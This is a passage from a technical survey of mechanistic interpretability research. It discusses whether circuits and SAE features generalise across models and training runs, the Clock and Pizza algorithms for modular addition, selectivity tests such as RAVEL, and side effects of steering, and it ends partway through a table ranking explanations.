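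Nearly all the results in this section are of the middle kind, so the set of prompts is part of the claim. An experiment on sentences with two names does not by itself establish that "these heads carry out IOI in GPT-2 small". To support that broader claim, researchers need either tests on the variants it covers or a reason to think the same mechanism handles them all. Tests that used letters in place of names gave evidence against the broader claim.

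The copying result is broader, because Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it across word frequencies, in five models and with several methods, but the tests limit this result too. Their circuits don't distinguish where in the prompt an edge operates, so a circuit could appear to transfer between two conditions even if they use the same edge at different positions. The smallest advantage the comparison could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed a small amount of specialisation.

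## Does the explanation hold in other models?

Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable copying circuits in five Pythia models, but they had to search for new circuits in each model. Researchers can't run a circuit from Pythia-70m in Pythia-1.4b, because the two models have different heads and edges. So before asking whether an explanation holds in another model, researchers have to say what the two models would have in common if it did.

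### What two networks could share

Even two models of the same design don't correspond head by head. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, wouldn't change the model's outputs, so nothing makes the third head learn the same function in every run.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

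- **Function:** some component in each model does the same job.
- **Position:** the components sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Relation:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

A claim that two models use the same algorithm is about both function (what each part does) and relation (how each part feeds into the next).

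Trott tested development and position on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the previous one. The test covered four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each using a different seed. At 16 points in training, Trott gave every model the same ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

Strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The growth curves of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly. The position of the strongest 1-back heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their position varied even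 more between models of different sizes.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. Each curve also tracks whichever head has the highest score at the time, so it wouldn't show whether the function moved from one head to another. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so whether they perform the same function in each model is still untested.

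### Features that do not recur

Many features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't reappear when the SAE is retrained on the same language model, which is an easier test than appearing in a different model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the SAE's seed and kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same.

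Each feature of one SAE was paired with a feature of another so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features had no match in the other eight.

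The overlap in features depends partly on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs with a different activation function and found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs of that type share more features. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Features without a match can still be meaningful. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

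*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the result less worrying. It reports that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The other features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Some of these also belong to groups that do recur, because two SAEs can cover the same small subspace with different sets of directions. A claim about the subspace would then hold for both SAEs even though a claim about one direction in it would not.

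### The same algorithm with different heads

For circuits, the main evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The paper follows four simple tasks, including IOI, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped to continue sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday", lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

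Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the IOI algorithm separately to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they ablated the heads that should supply it with information, and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. These shares changed little over the rest of training and were also high in the larger models.

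The larger models use heads that detect a repeated name directly, but Pythia-160m does not. GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely, whereas heads of the same type in the Pythia models help by suppressing the wrong name. So even a correct description of what a head does in one model may not be enough to predict whether the same type of head helps or hurts in another.

This is good evidence for a stable algorithm, but Tigges and colleagues selected the heads again at each point in training, keeping those that behaved as the algorithm requires and whose ablation hurt performance. Their measure therefore shows only that some heads fill each role. A share of 50% also means that the algorithm may leave much of the computation undescribed. They studied one family of models, all trained on the same data, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

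### Two procedures for modular addition

Networks can also differ in the algorithm they use, at least on one way of describing it. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers like the task because they can test a small network on every possible input.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) had worked out how a small transformer does it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named that procedure the Clock and described it for addition modulo 59:

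1. Place the inputs a and b on a circle, at angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. Add the two angles. Since cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), this requires multiplication, which attention can perform.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues found another procedure in networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. These networks also place a and b on a circle, but then take the midpoint between them, which is

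cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 2 and 8 + 8 both give 4, and their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre. The network has to treat the two sides alike, which takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Because the possible answers divide the disc into slices, Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the Pizza. Its score for a candidate c is

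|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. A Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one of its circles and 91.4% of the time with three. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

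Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas, which make different predictions. In the network with fixed attention, after they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the difference between a and b, as the Clock formula predicts. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from one procedure to the other.

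Neither procedure describes every network that solves the task. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition, including this one.

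### A more abstract description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm in different ways. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

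On their account, each frequency in the network plays the part of one remainder, but less exactly. Its neurons respond to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, including the right answer. The network then adds up the evidence from all m frequencies, so that a candidate c receives the total

cos(2πf₁(c−a−b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(c−a−b)/n)

where n is the modulus and each f is a frequency. For the right answer every term is 1. For a wrong answer some terms are smaller, and different frequencies favour different wrong answers.

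This description covers ordinary feed-forward networks as well as Clock and Pizza networks, with one to four layers. It also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound showing that when the modulus n is 59, five random frequencies are enough for the right answer to win by more than 0.1 per frequency with at least 90% probability. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

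The description leaves out how the network combines a with b. The total above is the Clock's score summed over the circles, without the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| that distinguishes the Pizza. A researcher who knew only the abstract algorithm could not predict that a Pizza circle fails when a and b are opposite each other on it.

The description is also hard to contradict. By definition, a set of "close" numbers can be anything from a few neighbours to the whole circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about these sets. Most of their evidence therefore shows that the neurons respond in waves. Both that finding and the prediction about the number of frequencies could have turned out false, but neither confirms much about the remainder-like algorithm in particular. An earlier attempt at a general description failed. Chughtai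 and colleagues extended the Clock to other mathematical groups, including permutations, but Stander and colleagues (2024) later found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under the same conditions.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained, looking at the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja's team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

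Their proof assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. This rules out the Clock, which needs a product, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. It fits first-layer neurons closely, but McCracken and colleagues found waves in a + b in later layers of deeper transformers. The output differences that Zhong and colleagues measured also remain under the new analysis. The two networks can have the same geometry in one layer and still differ in which sums they handle with a large margin, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on which of these facts the description is meant to cover.

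Part of the abstract explanation seems to hold in a full-size language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama-3.1-8B adds using several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It uses the same circles to work out which month comes six months after August. Llama combines circles as the small networks do, but its periods reflect decimal numbers rather than the modulus of the task.

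### Why general descriptions are harder to test

An explanation can name particular parts of a model or describe what a certain kind of part does. Anyone can check the claim "These 26 heads carry out IOI in GPT-2 small" by ablating everything else in that model. The claim doesn't apply to Pythia-160m, where the same head numbers refer to unrelated heads.

The three-step description of IOI applies to Pythia-160m, but researchers first have to decide which heads play which role. Each of the model's 144 heads can have one of three roles or none, so there are 4¹⁴⁴ possible assignments, or about 10⁸⁷. Tests of what each head does rule out nearly all of them. But researchers choose those tests and the scores that count as a pass, and every choice gives the description another chance to fit. Flexible alignment maps cause the same problem within a single model.

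Generality of this kind therefore depends partly on the level of description. Leaving out the head numbers, or how a network combines a and b, makes a description true of more models but also removes details that could have proved it wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the tests before they look at the new model, and by predicting something they did not use to assign the roles. One such prediction is the number of frequencies in a network. A more demanding one would be a list of the inputs on which the new model should fail.

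### Does failure to transfer count against an explanation?

On one view, an explanation of one model doesn't need to hold in others. An explanation of GPT-2 small is a claim about that model alone, so experiments on Pythia can't disprove it. Someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to use needs to know how that model works, even if no other model works the same way. Trott calls this approach idiographic, a term from psychology for the study of individual cases, and accepts that those who adopt it need not worry about generalisation. Automated methods make the approach more practical, because researchers can use them to search for circuits in each new model.

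The opposing view is that science aims at general claims, and that a finding nobody can repeat elsewhere has little scientific value. Trott argues that the field already assumes this, since researchers study small models in the hope of learning about others. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that if networks share features and circuits, researchers can catalogue them once, but if not, they may have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing. Trott adds that automation would not remove the need for general claims, because someone would still have to make sense of thousands of separate results.

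Joshi and colleagues (2026) list findings that fail to generalise as a recurring pitfall of interpretability, but they ask researchers to state the conditions under which a conclusion should transfer. This seems the fairest standard, because finding a different circuit in another model counts against a claim about "how language models do IOI" but not against a description of one model.

The single-model view also has a weakness, because developers often keep training a model that is in use or fine-tune it for new tasks. An explanation of Pythia-160m that included the layer-4 name mover would have been correct at 10 billion tokens of training and wrong at 40 billion, even though the model still solved the task in much the same way. Anyone who relies on a list of heads has to check it again after every update.

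## Does an intervention change only what it is meant to change?

A faithful, sparse and general explanation can still include parts of the model that contribute to other behaviours. Ablating those parts to remove one behaviour may damage the others. The selectivity criterion covers this problem. Mueller and colleagues write that the field assumes a faithful and sparse explanation will also be selective, and that this assumption still needs checking.

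### What "selective" can mean

The word has two other uses in research on neural networks. A neuron is called selective if it responds to one class of input more than to the rest. A common index is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on its preferred class and μ₂ is its average on everything else. A neuron that averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on other pictures scores 0.8. The index describes what the neuron responds to. It doesn't measure what the neuron causes, and later layers may ignore it altogether.

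The other use of "selectivity" concerns probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe may succeed because the activations contain the property, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore also trained each probe on a control task in which every word had an arbitrary label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scored 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task would have a selectivity of 25 points. Selectivity in this sense is a property of the probe, whereas in the survey's sense it concerns the model's behaviour.

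A circuit is selective if its components serve only the target behaviour, whereas an intervention is selective if it changes the target behaviour with few off-target effects. Either can be selective without the other. An attention head may contribute to two tasks through different directions in its output. Ablating the head then damages both tasks, but changing one of the directions affects only the task that uses it. Conversely, a very large steering vector can disrupt the whole model even if the feature it amplifies has a single role.

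Researchers can also check whether a circuit serves another task by running the circuit alone on that task to see whether it is sufficient, or by ablating it to see whether the model needs it for that task. Suppose the circuits for IOI and for repeating a phone number share the heads that detect repetition but use different heads to write their answers. The IOI circuit would fail to repeat phone numbers when run alone, because it lacks the heads that write them. But ablating it would still stop the model from repeating phone numbers, because the model would lose the shared heads.

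### Testing for change and for no change

A test of selectivity must measure at least whether the target changed and whether everything else stayed the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures both. It covers five types of entity, including cities, verbs and occupations, and every entity has several attributes. For each of the 3,552 cities, for example, the attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find the part of the model's activations that holds one attribute and none of the others.

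To test a candidate for the continent attribute, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the candidate part of the activations.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and patch in the part recorded for Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same patch on "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The benchmark turns the results into three scores:

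- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value.
- **Iso** is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the mean of the two, ½ · (Cause + Iso).

A Disentangle score has to be above 0.5 to be evidence that a candidate isolates an attribute, because two kinds of useless candidate can score 0.5. An empty candidate changes nothing, so if the two cities differ on every attribute, it has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. A candidate that contains everything the model represents about the city has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. Even a score of 0.7 could come from a strong intervention with many side effects (Cause 0.9, Iso 0.5) or a weak one with few (Cause 0.5, Iso 0.9), so the two parts are more informative than their mean.

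Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of DAS that they trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. This gave it an advantage because the benchmark measures the same two things, although the tests used entities or prompt templates that were not in the training data. SAEs were at a disadvantage because the researchers patched a feature by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Some of the changes in other attributes could therefore come from reconstruction error rather than from a failure to separate the attributes.

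Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, go further and make the two measurements on separate sets of prompts. Their method looks for parts of a network that correspond to the variables of a proposed algorithm by comparing how changes to each affect the output. For each variable, they test *sensitivity* on pairs of prompts that differ in that variable and *invariance* on pairs that do not. They explain that earlier work mixed the two kinds of pair, which can give a high score to a method that has found nothing. If 900 of 1,000 pairs leave the variable unchanged, an intervention that does nothing is right 90% of the time.

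The simplest task is to decide whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. The variables are "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal". In a network with three layers of 16 neurons, PLOT scored at least 0.99 on sensitivity and invariance for both variables, and DAS did slightly better. These results are convincing because an intervention that does nothing would score 0 on sensitivity. For binary addition, the main results give only the average of the two measurements, and an intervention that does nothing would score 0.5. The weakest variant of PLOT scored 0.77, but the average doesn't show whether it missed real changes or caused unwanted ones.

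Chang and colleagues tested a language model, Gemma-2-2B, only on pairs of prompts where the variable changes. The model answered multiple-choice questions such as "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?" The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Some of these pairs still test selectivity. For example, the original prompt may have the options A to D with "yellow" at C, while the other prompt has the options H, T, P and X with "yellow" at T. If an intervention copies only the position from the other prompt, the model should answer B, the second letter in the original prompt. If it also copies the letter, the model answers T, which counts as a mistake.

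The letter variable has no such safeguard, because the expected answer is T even if the intervention copies everything. Replacing the whole state at the last token in one late layer gave the expected answer on 96.5 to 98.5% of the tuning pairs, while the best smaller intervention averaged 95.8% on the test pairs. The least selective intervention therefore did at least as well as the others when the test measured only sensitivity.

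### Matched controls

Ablating almost any part of a network does some general damage, so researchers need to compare off-target effects with those of a matched control. For the control, they make the same intervention on similar components that have no known connection to the concept. These components should come from the same layers and have similar activation strengths, because a larger change to the activations usually does more damage.

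Suppose ablating the IOI heads lowers accuracy by 60 points on IOI and by 10 points on repeating phone numbers. If ablating random heads from the same layers lowers accuracy by 2 points on IOI and 9 points on phone numbers, most of the drop on phone numbers is not specific to the IOI heads. If ablating the random heads lowers phone-number accuracy by only 1 point, the IOI heads probably contribute to repeating phone numbers. Many circuit studies run random controls on the target task, but to judge selectivity, random controls on the other task matter just as much.

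Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied SAE features in networks that solve equations from physics. They looked for features that track a physical quantity, such as the position of a shock wave, then removed each one and measured where the solution changed. They subtracted the feature's contribution directly from the network's activations, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not affect the result. For concepts with a clear spatial structure, removing these features had a more concentrated effect than removing matched random ones, by 0.04 to 0.44 on their localisation score. At the low end of that range, the chosen feature differs little from a random one. A concentrated effect is also only indirect evidence of selectivity, since two physical quantities can change in the same place.

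### Do faithfulness and sparsity bring selectivity?

There is some reason to expect sparse circuits to be selective, since a circuit with fewer parts is less likely to include parts that belong to another task. But researchers usually measure faithfulness and sparsity on one data set, and neither score depends on how the model behaves on other data. A search for the smallest faithful circuit may even select shared parts. If a model can solve a task through ten edges used only for that task or through five edges that many tasks use, the five shared edges make the smaller circuit.

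The clearest counterexample is an experiment in which Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks. They searched for one circuit on addition problems, one on the entity-binding prompts about objects in boxes, and one on an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on held-out prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
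|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task. The score of −0.17 is below 0 because the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than the fully ablated model. The mixed circuit is no larger than the single-task circuits and does each task at least as well as the circuit built for it. Ranking the circuits for either task by faithfulness and sparsity alone would put the mixed circuit first or equal first, even though it combines two mechanisms.

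The mixed circuit's edges confirm that it combines the two single-task circuits. Of these edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across the other task pairs, models and search methods, 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges appear in at least one single-task circuit.

Because the circuits are equal in size, these shares also show how much of each single-task circuit the mixed circuit retains. It contains 83% of the edges in the entity-binding circuit but only 43% of those in the arithmetic circuit, yet it scores the same on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit does. This suggests that many of the arithmetic circuit's edges were unnecessary. The researchers had fixed the size at 5%, so the search had to reach that size even if the task needed fewer edges. When the limit is larger than one task needs, the circuit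 has room for edges from another task's mechanism.

The mixed circuit is arguably selective for the data it came from, and researchers would easily recognise arithmetic and entity binding as separate tasks. With less familiar behaviour, however, they don't know in advance whether their prompts involve one mechanism or several, and they can't determine this from a high faithfulness score. The assumption held up better for the single-task circuits, which failed on each other's tasks even though the search didn't require them to.

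That failure shows only that neither circuit is sufficient for the other's task. Each circuit shares at least 28% of its edges with the other, so ablating the arithmetic circuit could still damage entity binding. Someone who wanted to remove one ability and keep the other would have to test for such damage separately.

### Circuits for language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, ran the same kind of cross-task test on ten tasks in five models. Neuroscience studies suggest that the human brain handles language and arithmetic in largely separate areas, and they wanted to know whether LLMs do something similar. For each task, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 2.5% of the edges, then measured its faithfulness on every other task.

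The table shows five of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. "Calculation" means working out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3, and "spelling out" means writing the same expression in words. The other three tasks are choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, and naming a category, such as "flower" for roses.

| Circuit found on | Calculation | Spelling out | Verb | Pronoun | Category |
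|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Verb | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Pronoun | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Category | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate. The calculation circuit supports this, because it recovers very little of the pronoun and category tasks. The category circuit is weaker evidence, because it scores 0.34 on calculation, which is 59% of the calculation circuit's own score. In Qwen3-8B the figure is 48%. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how well a random circuit of the same size does on calculation. If it also recovers about 0.3, the overlap has nothing to do with language.

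Some apparent overlap comes from how the researchers scored answers. One task asks for the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5", which is "2 * 5". In Llama-3.1-8B, the task's own circuit scored 0.51, and eight of the nine other circuits scored between 0.40 and 0.45, including those for verbs and pronouns. These circuits probably don't all contain the rules for the order of operations. The main experiments scored only the first token of the answer, so a circuit just had to favour "2" over "6". When the researchers scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse on this task.

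The circuit for analysing sentence structure was the only one that clearly failed in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.12. Kisako and colleagues had included this task because analysing sentences and analysing arithmetic both involve deciding which parts belong together, so a shared mechanism seemed most likely there. The arithmetic version of the circuit scored only 0.26 on sentences, compared with 0.75 for the sentence circuit. The circuit for spelling out expressions scored 0.64 on sentences. Spelling out expressions and analysing sentences both require the model to find a particular item in the prompt and write it, or a translation of it, which may explain more of the overlap than any similarity between grammar and arithmetic.

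Circuit size also affected how separate the tasks looked. In another test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task. The circuits for converting expressions between symbols and words then did worse on other tasks than they had at the fixed size. At that size they had scored 0.98 and 0.99 on their own tasks, so they probably included edges they did not need, like the arithmetic circuit in the mixture experiment. The calculation circuit scored only 0.60 at the fixed size and would have had to grow to reach 0.85. Sparsity seems to help selectivity, but only if the size limit is tight for the task.

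### Side effects of steering

The side effects of steering can be hard to foresee. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether the properties of an SAE feature can predict the side effects of steering with it before anyone does so. Duan cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who found that steering with SAE features improved the safety behaviour they targeted but made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

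Duan took 300 SAE features in each of four models and added one feature at a time at the last token of many short texts. Some of the texts activated the feature naturally and others did not. Two measures describe what happened:

- *Stability* is the average |cos(Δ, Δ̄)|, where Δ is the change in the model's logits on one text and Δ̄ is the average change over all texts. It is 1 if steering always moves the output along the same line.
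- *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

Duan then tried to predict both measures from properties that can be computed without steering, such as how close the feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active at the same time as they are, and how directly it affects the logits. The predictions were better than chance but far from exact. For the number of later features affected, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

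In a more practical test, Duan used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" features from a held-out set, then steered with them on new texts. The table gives the averages for each group. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability (clean / messy) | Collateral spread (clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 * | 3.49 / 4.01 * |
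| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 * | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.43 / 0.45 * |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.21 / 0.28 * |

Choosing clean features over messy ones can reduce an intervention's side effects, but it doesn't remove them. The best evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where collateral spread was about 26% lower and the two kinds of feature had equally strong effects overall. The reduction in GPT-2 small was 13% and was not statistically significant after the strictest correction. In Gemma-2-2B it was only 4%, and a small difference in effect strength may account for part of it.

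The low stability in the two larger models may matter more to someone who wants to steer them. An average of about 0.2 means that adding the same feature moves the output in quite different directions depending on the text. The values aren't directly comparable across models, though, because Duan steered Pythia-70M in the fifth of its six layers, which left little computation to change the effect, and Llama-3.1-8B about halfway through.

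Neither measure quite captures selectivity, because Duan did not specify what each feature was supposed to change. Amplifying a feature for French text should affect later features for French words, but those effects also count towards the collateral spread. A feature could also be perfectly stable and still always have the same unwanted effect. A two-sided test like RAVEL's would require a target behaviour for each feature, which would be laborious for hundreds of them.

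Side effects may come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that some feature directions must then overlap, so reading the value of one feature also picks up part of another. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 5 units along one raises the reading along the other by 1. Later layers may not respond to such a small value. If they respond only to values above 1.5, for instance, the side effect appears only when more than 7.5 units are added.

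Duan's results support this explanation in some models. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of how many later features changed was how closely other feature directions crowded around the steered one, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, feature geometry predicted this number poorly, and the direct effect on the logits predicted it better. Overlap between directions is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

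Another cause is that an intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Huang and colleagues note that most conceivable interventions do this, which is why they patch in values from a real prompt. Even then, the combination may be new to the model, because no ordinary prompt gives it Tokyo's continent together with everything else about Paris. Steering is more likely to produce an unnatural state, since it adds the same amount whether or not the feature fits the text. Gao and Gao's ordinary-text means were an extreme case, making the model fail whichever heads remained. Duan's experiments do not separate this cause of side effects from others. That would require measuring how far the steered activations lie from ordinary ones, and whether the features that move them furthest also have the most side effects.

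### When the model shares its parts

Low selectivity can reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the explanation. If a model uses the same heads to track names and to repeat phone numbers, an accurate explanation of IOI has to include those heads, and a more selective one would leave out part of the mechanism. Similarly, Huang and colleagues argue that if no method can separate two attributes, that may reveal how the model organises its knowledge.

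Two of RAVEL's attributes are a city's country and its continent. The country determines the continent, so a model might compute the continent from the country. Replacing France with Japan in the model's representation of Paris would then also change the continent to Asia. Iso counts this as a side effect, even though the intervention itself changed only the country and the model correctly computed the continent from it.

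Kisako and colleagues found that two circuits sometimes had few edges in common, yet one could do much of the other's task. They suggest that sharing explains this too, because a small number of edges carry information for many tasks and so matter disproportionately. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by ablating only the shared edges to see whether both tasks fail, then ablating an equal number of edges that belong to just one circuit.

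The same approach could separate real sharing from an accidental mixture. In the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding, ablating the edges found only in the arithmetic circuit should damage arithmetic and leave entity binding mostly intact, and ablating the edges found only in the entity-binding circuit should do the reverse. If so, researchers can assign each of those edges to one task. Only the 28% of edges found in both circuits could still be shared, and some of those may be unnecessary for one task or both.

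Wrong answers after an intervention can help show what it changed. If replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's makes the model answer that Paris is in Asia, the model has probably inferred the continent from the new country, or the patch has also carried over Tokyo's continent. If the model outputs "Africa" or nonsense, the intervention has more likely damaged the computation. Patching the continent and checking the country helps to distinguish the first two explanations. If the country stays the same, the model probably derives the continent from the country. If the country changes too, each patch may contain both attributes.

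Varying the strength of an intervention can also help show what causes a side effect. If the side effect comes from slightly overlapping directions, it should fade faster than the intended effect as the intervention weakens, because later layers can filter out small amounts of interference. If both behaviours depend on the same component, they should weaken together. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2 small. At the usual strength and at half of it, features that the predictor had labelled clean had less collateral spread than messy ones, but doubling the usual strength reduced this advantage.

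None of these tests can prove that two behaviours are inseparable, because a better method might still separate them. The version of DAS trained on both of RAVEL's requirements did better than methods not trained to preserve other attributes, so some of the earlier side effects came from the methods, not the model. The evidence that two behaviours share part of the model is stronger when methods trained to avoid side effects still produce them, matched controls do not, and the circuit is no larger than its task requires.

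## Why is there no single ranking of explanations?

A researcher who has scored explanations on all four criteria still has to choose among them. Mueller and colleagues recommend the Pareto optimum, but this doesn't settle the choice because several explanations can be Pareto-optimal.

### Four scores, three winners

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance gives only a partial order, so it can leave some pairs unranked. The more criteria there are, the fewer pairs it ranks. If the criteria are independent and there are no ties, one explanation beats another on all k criteria with probability (1/2)^k. Either of the two could be the winner, so dominance ranks a share of 2 · (1/2)^k of all pairs, which is half with two criteria and one in eight with four. The share is smaller when criteria conflict, as faithfulness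 and sparsity usually do.

The following example uses invented numbers for three circuits that explain the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Share of edges kept | Generality | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.97 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

None of the three explanations is better than another on every criterion. A is the sparsest and most selective, C is the most faithful and general, and B is between them on all four.

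An average would rank all three, but it needs a sparsity score that rises as the circuit shrinks. One option is 1 minus the share of edges kept. Another is −log₁₀(share)/2, which is 0 for the full network and rises by 0.5 with each tenfold reduction in the share. The table shows four averages of the same measurements, with the highest in bold.

| Method of scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
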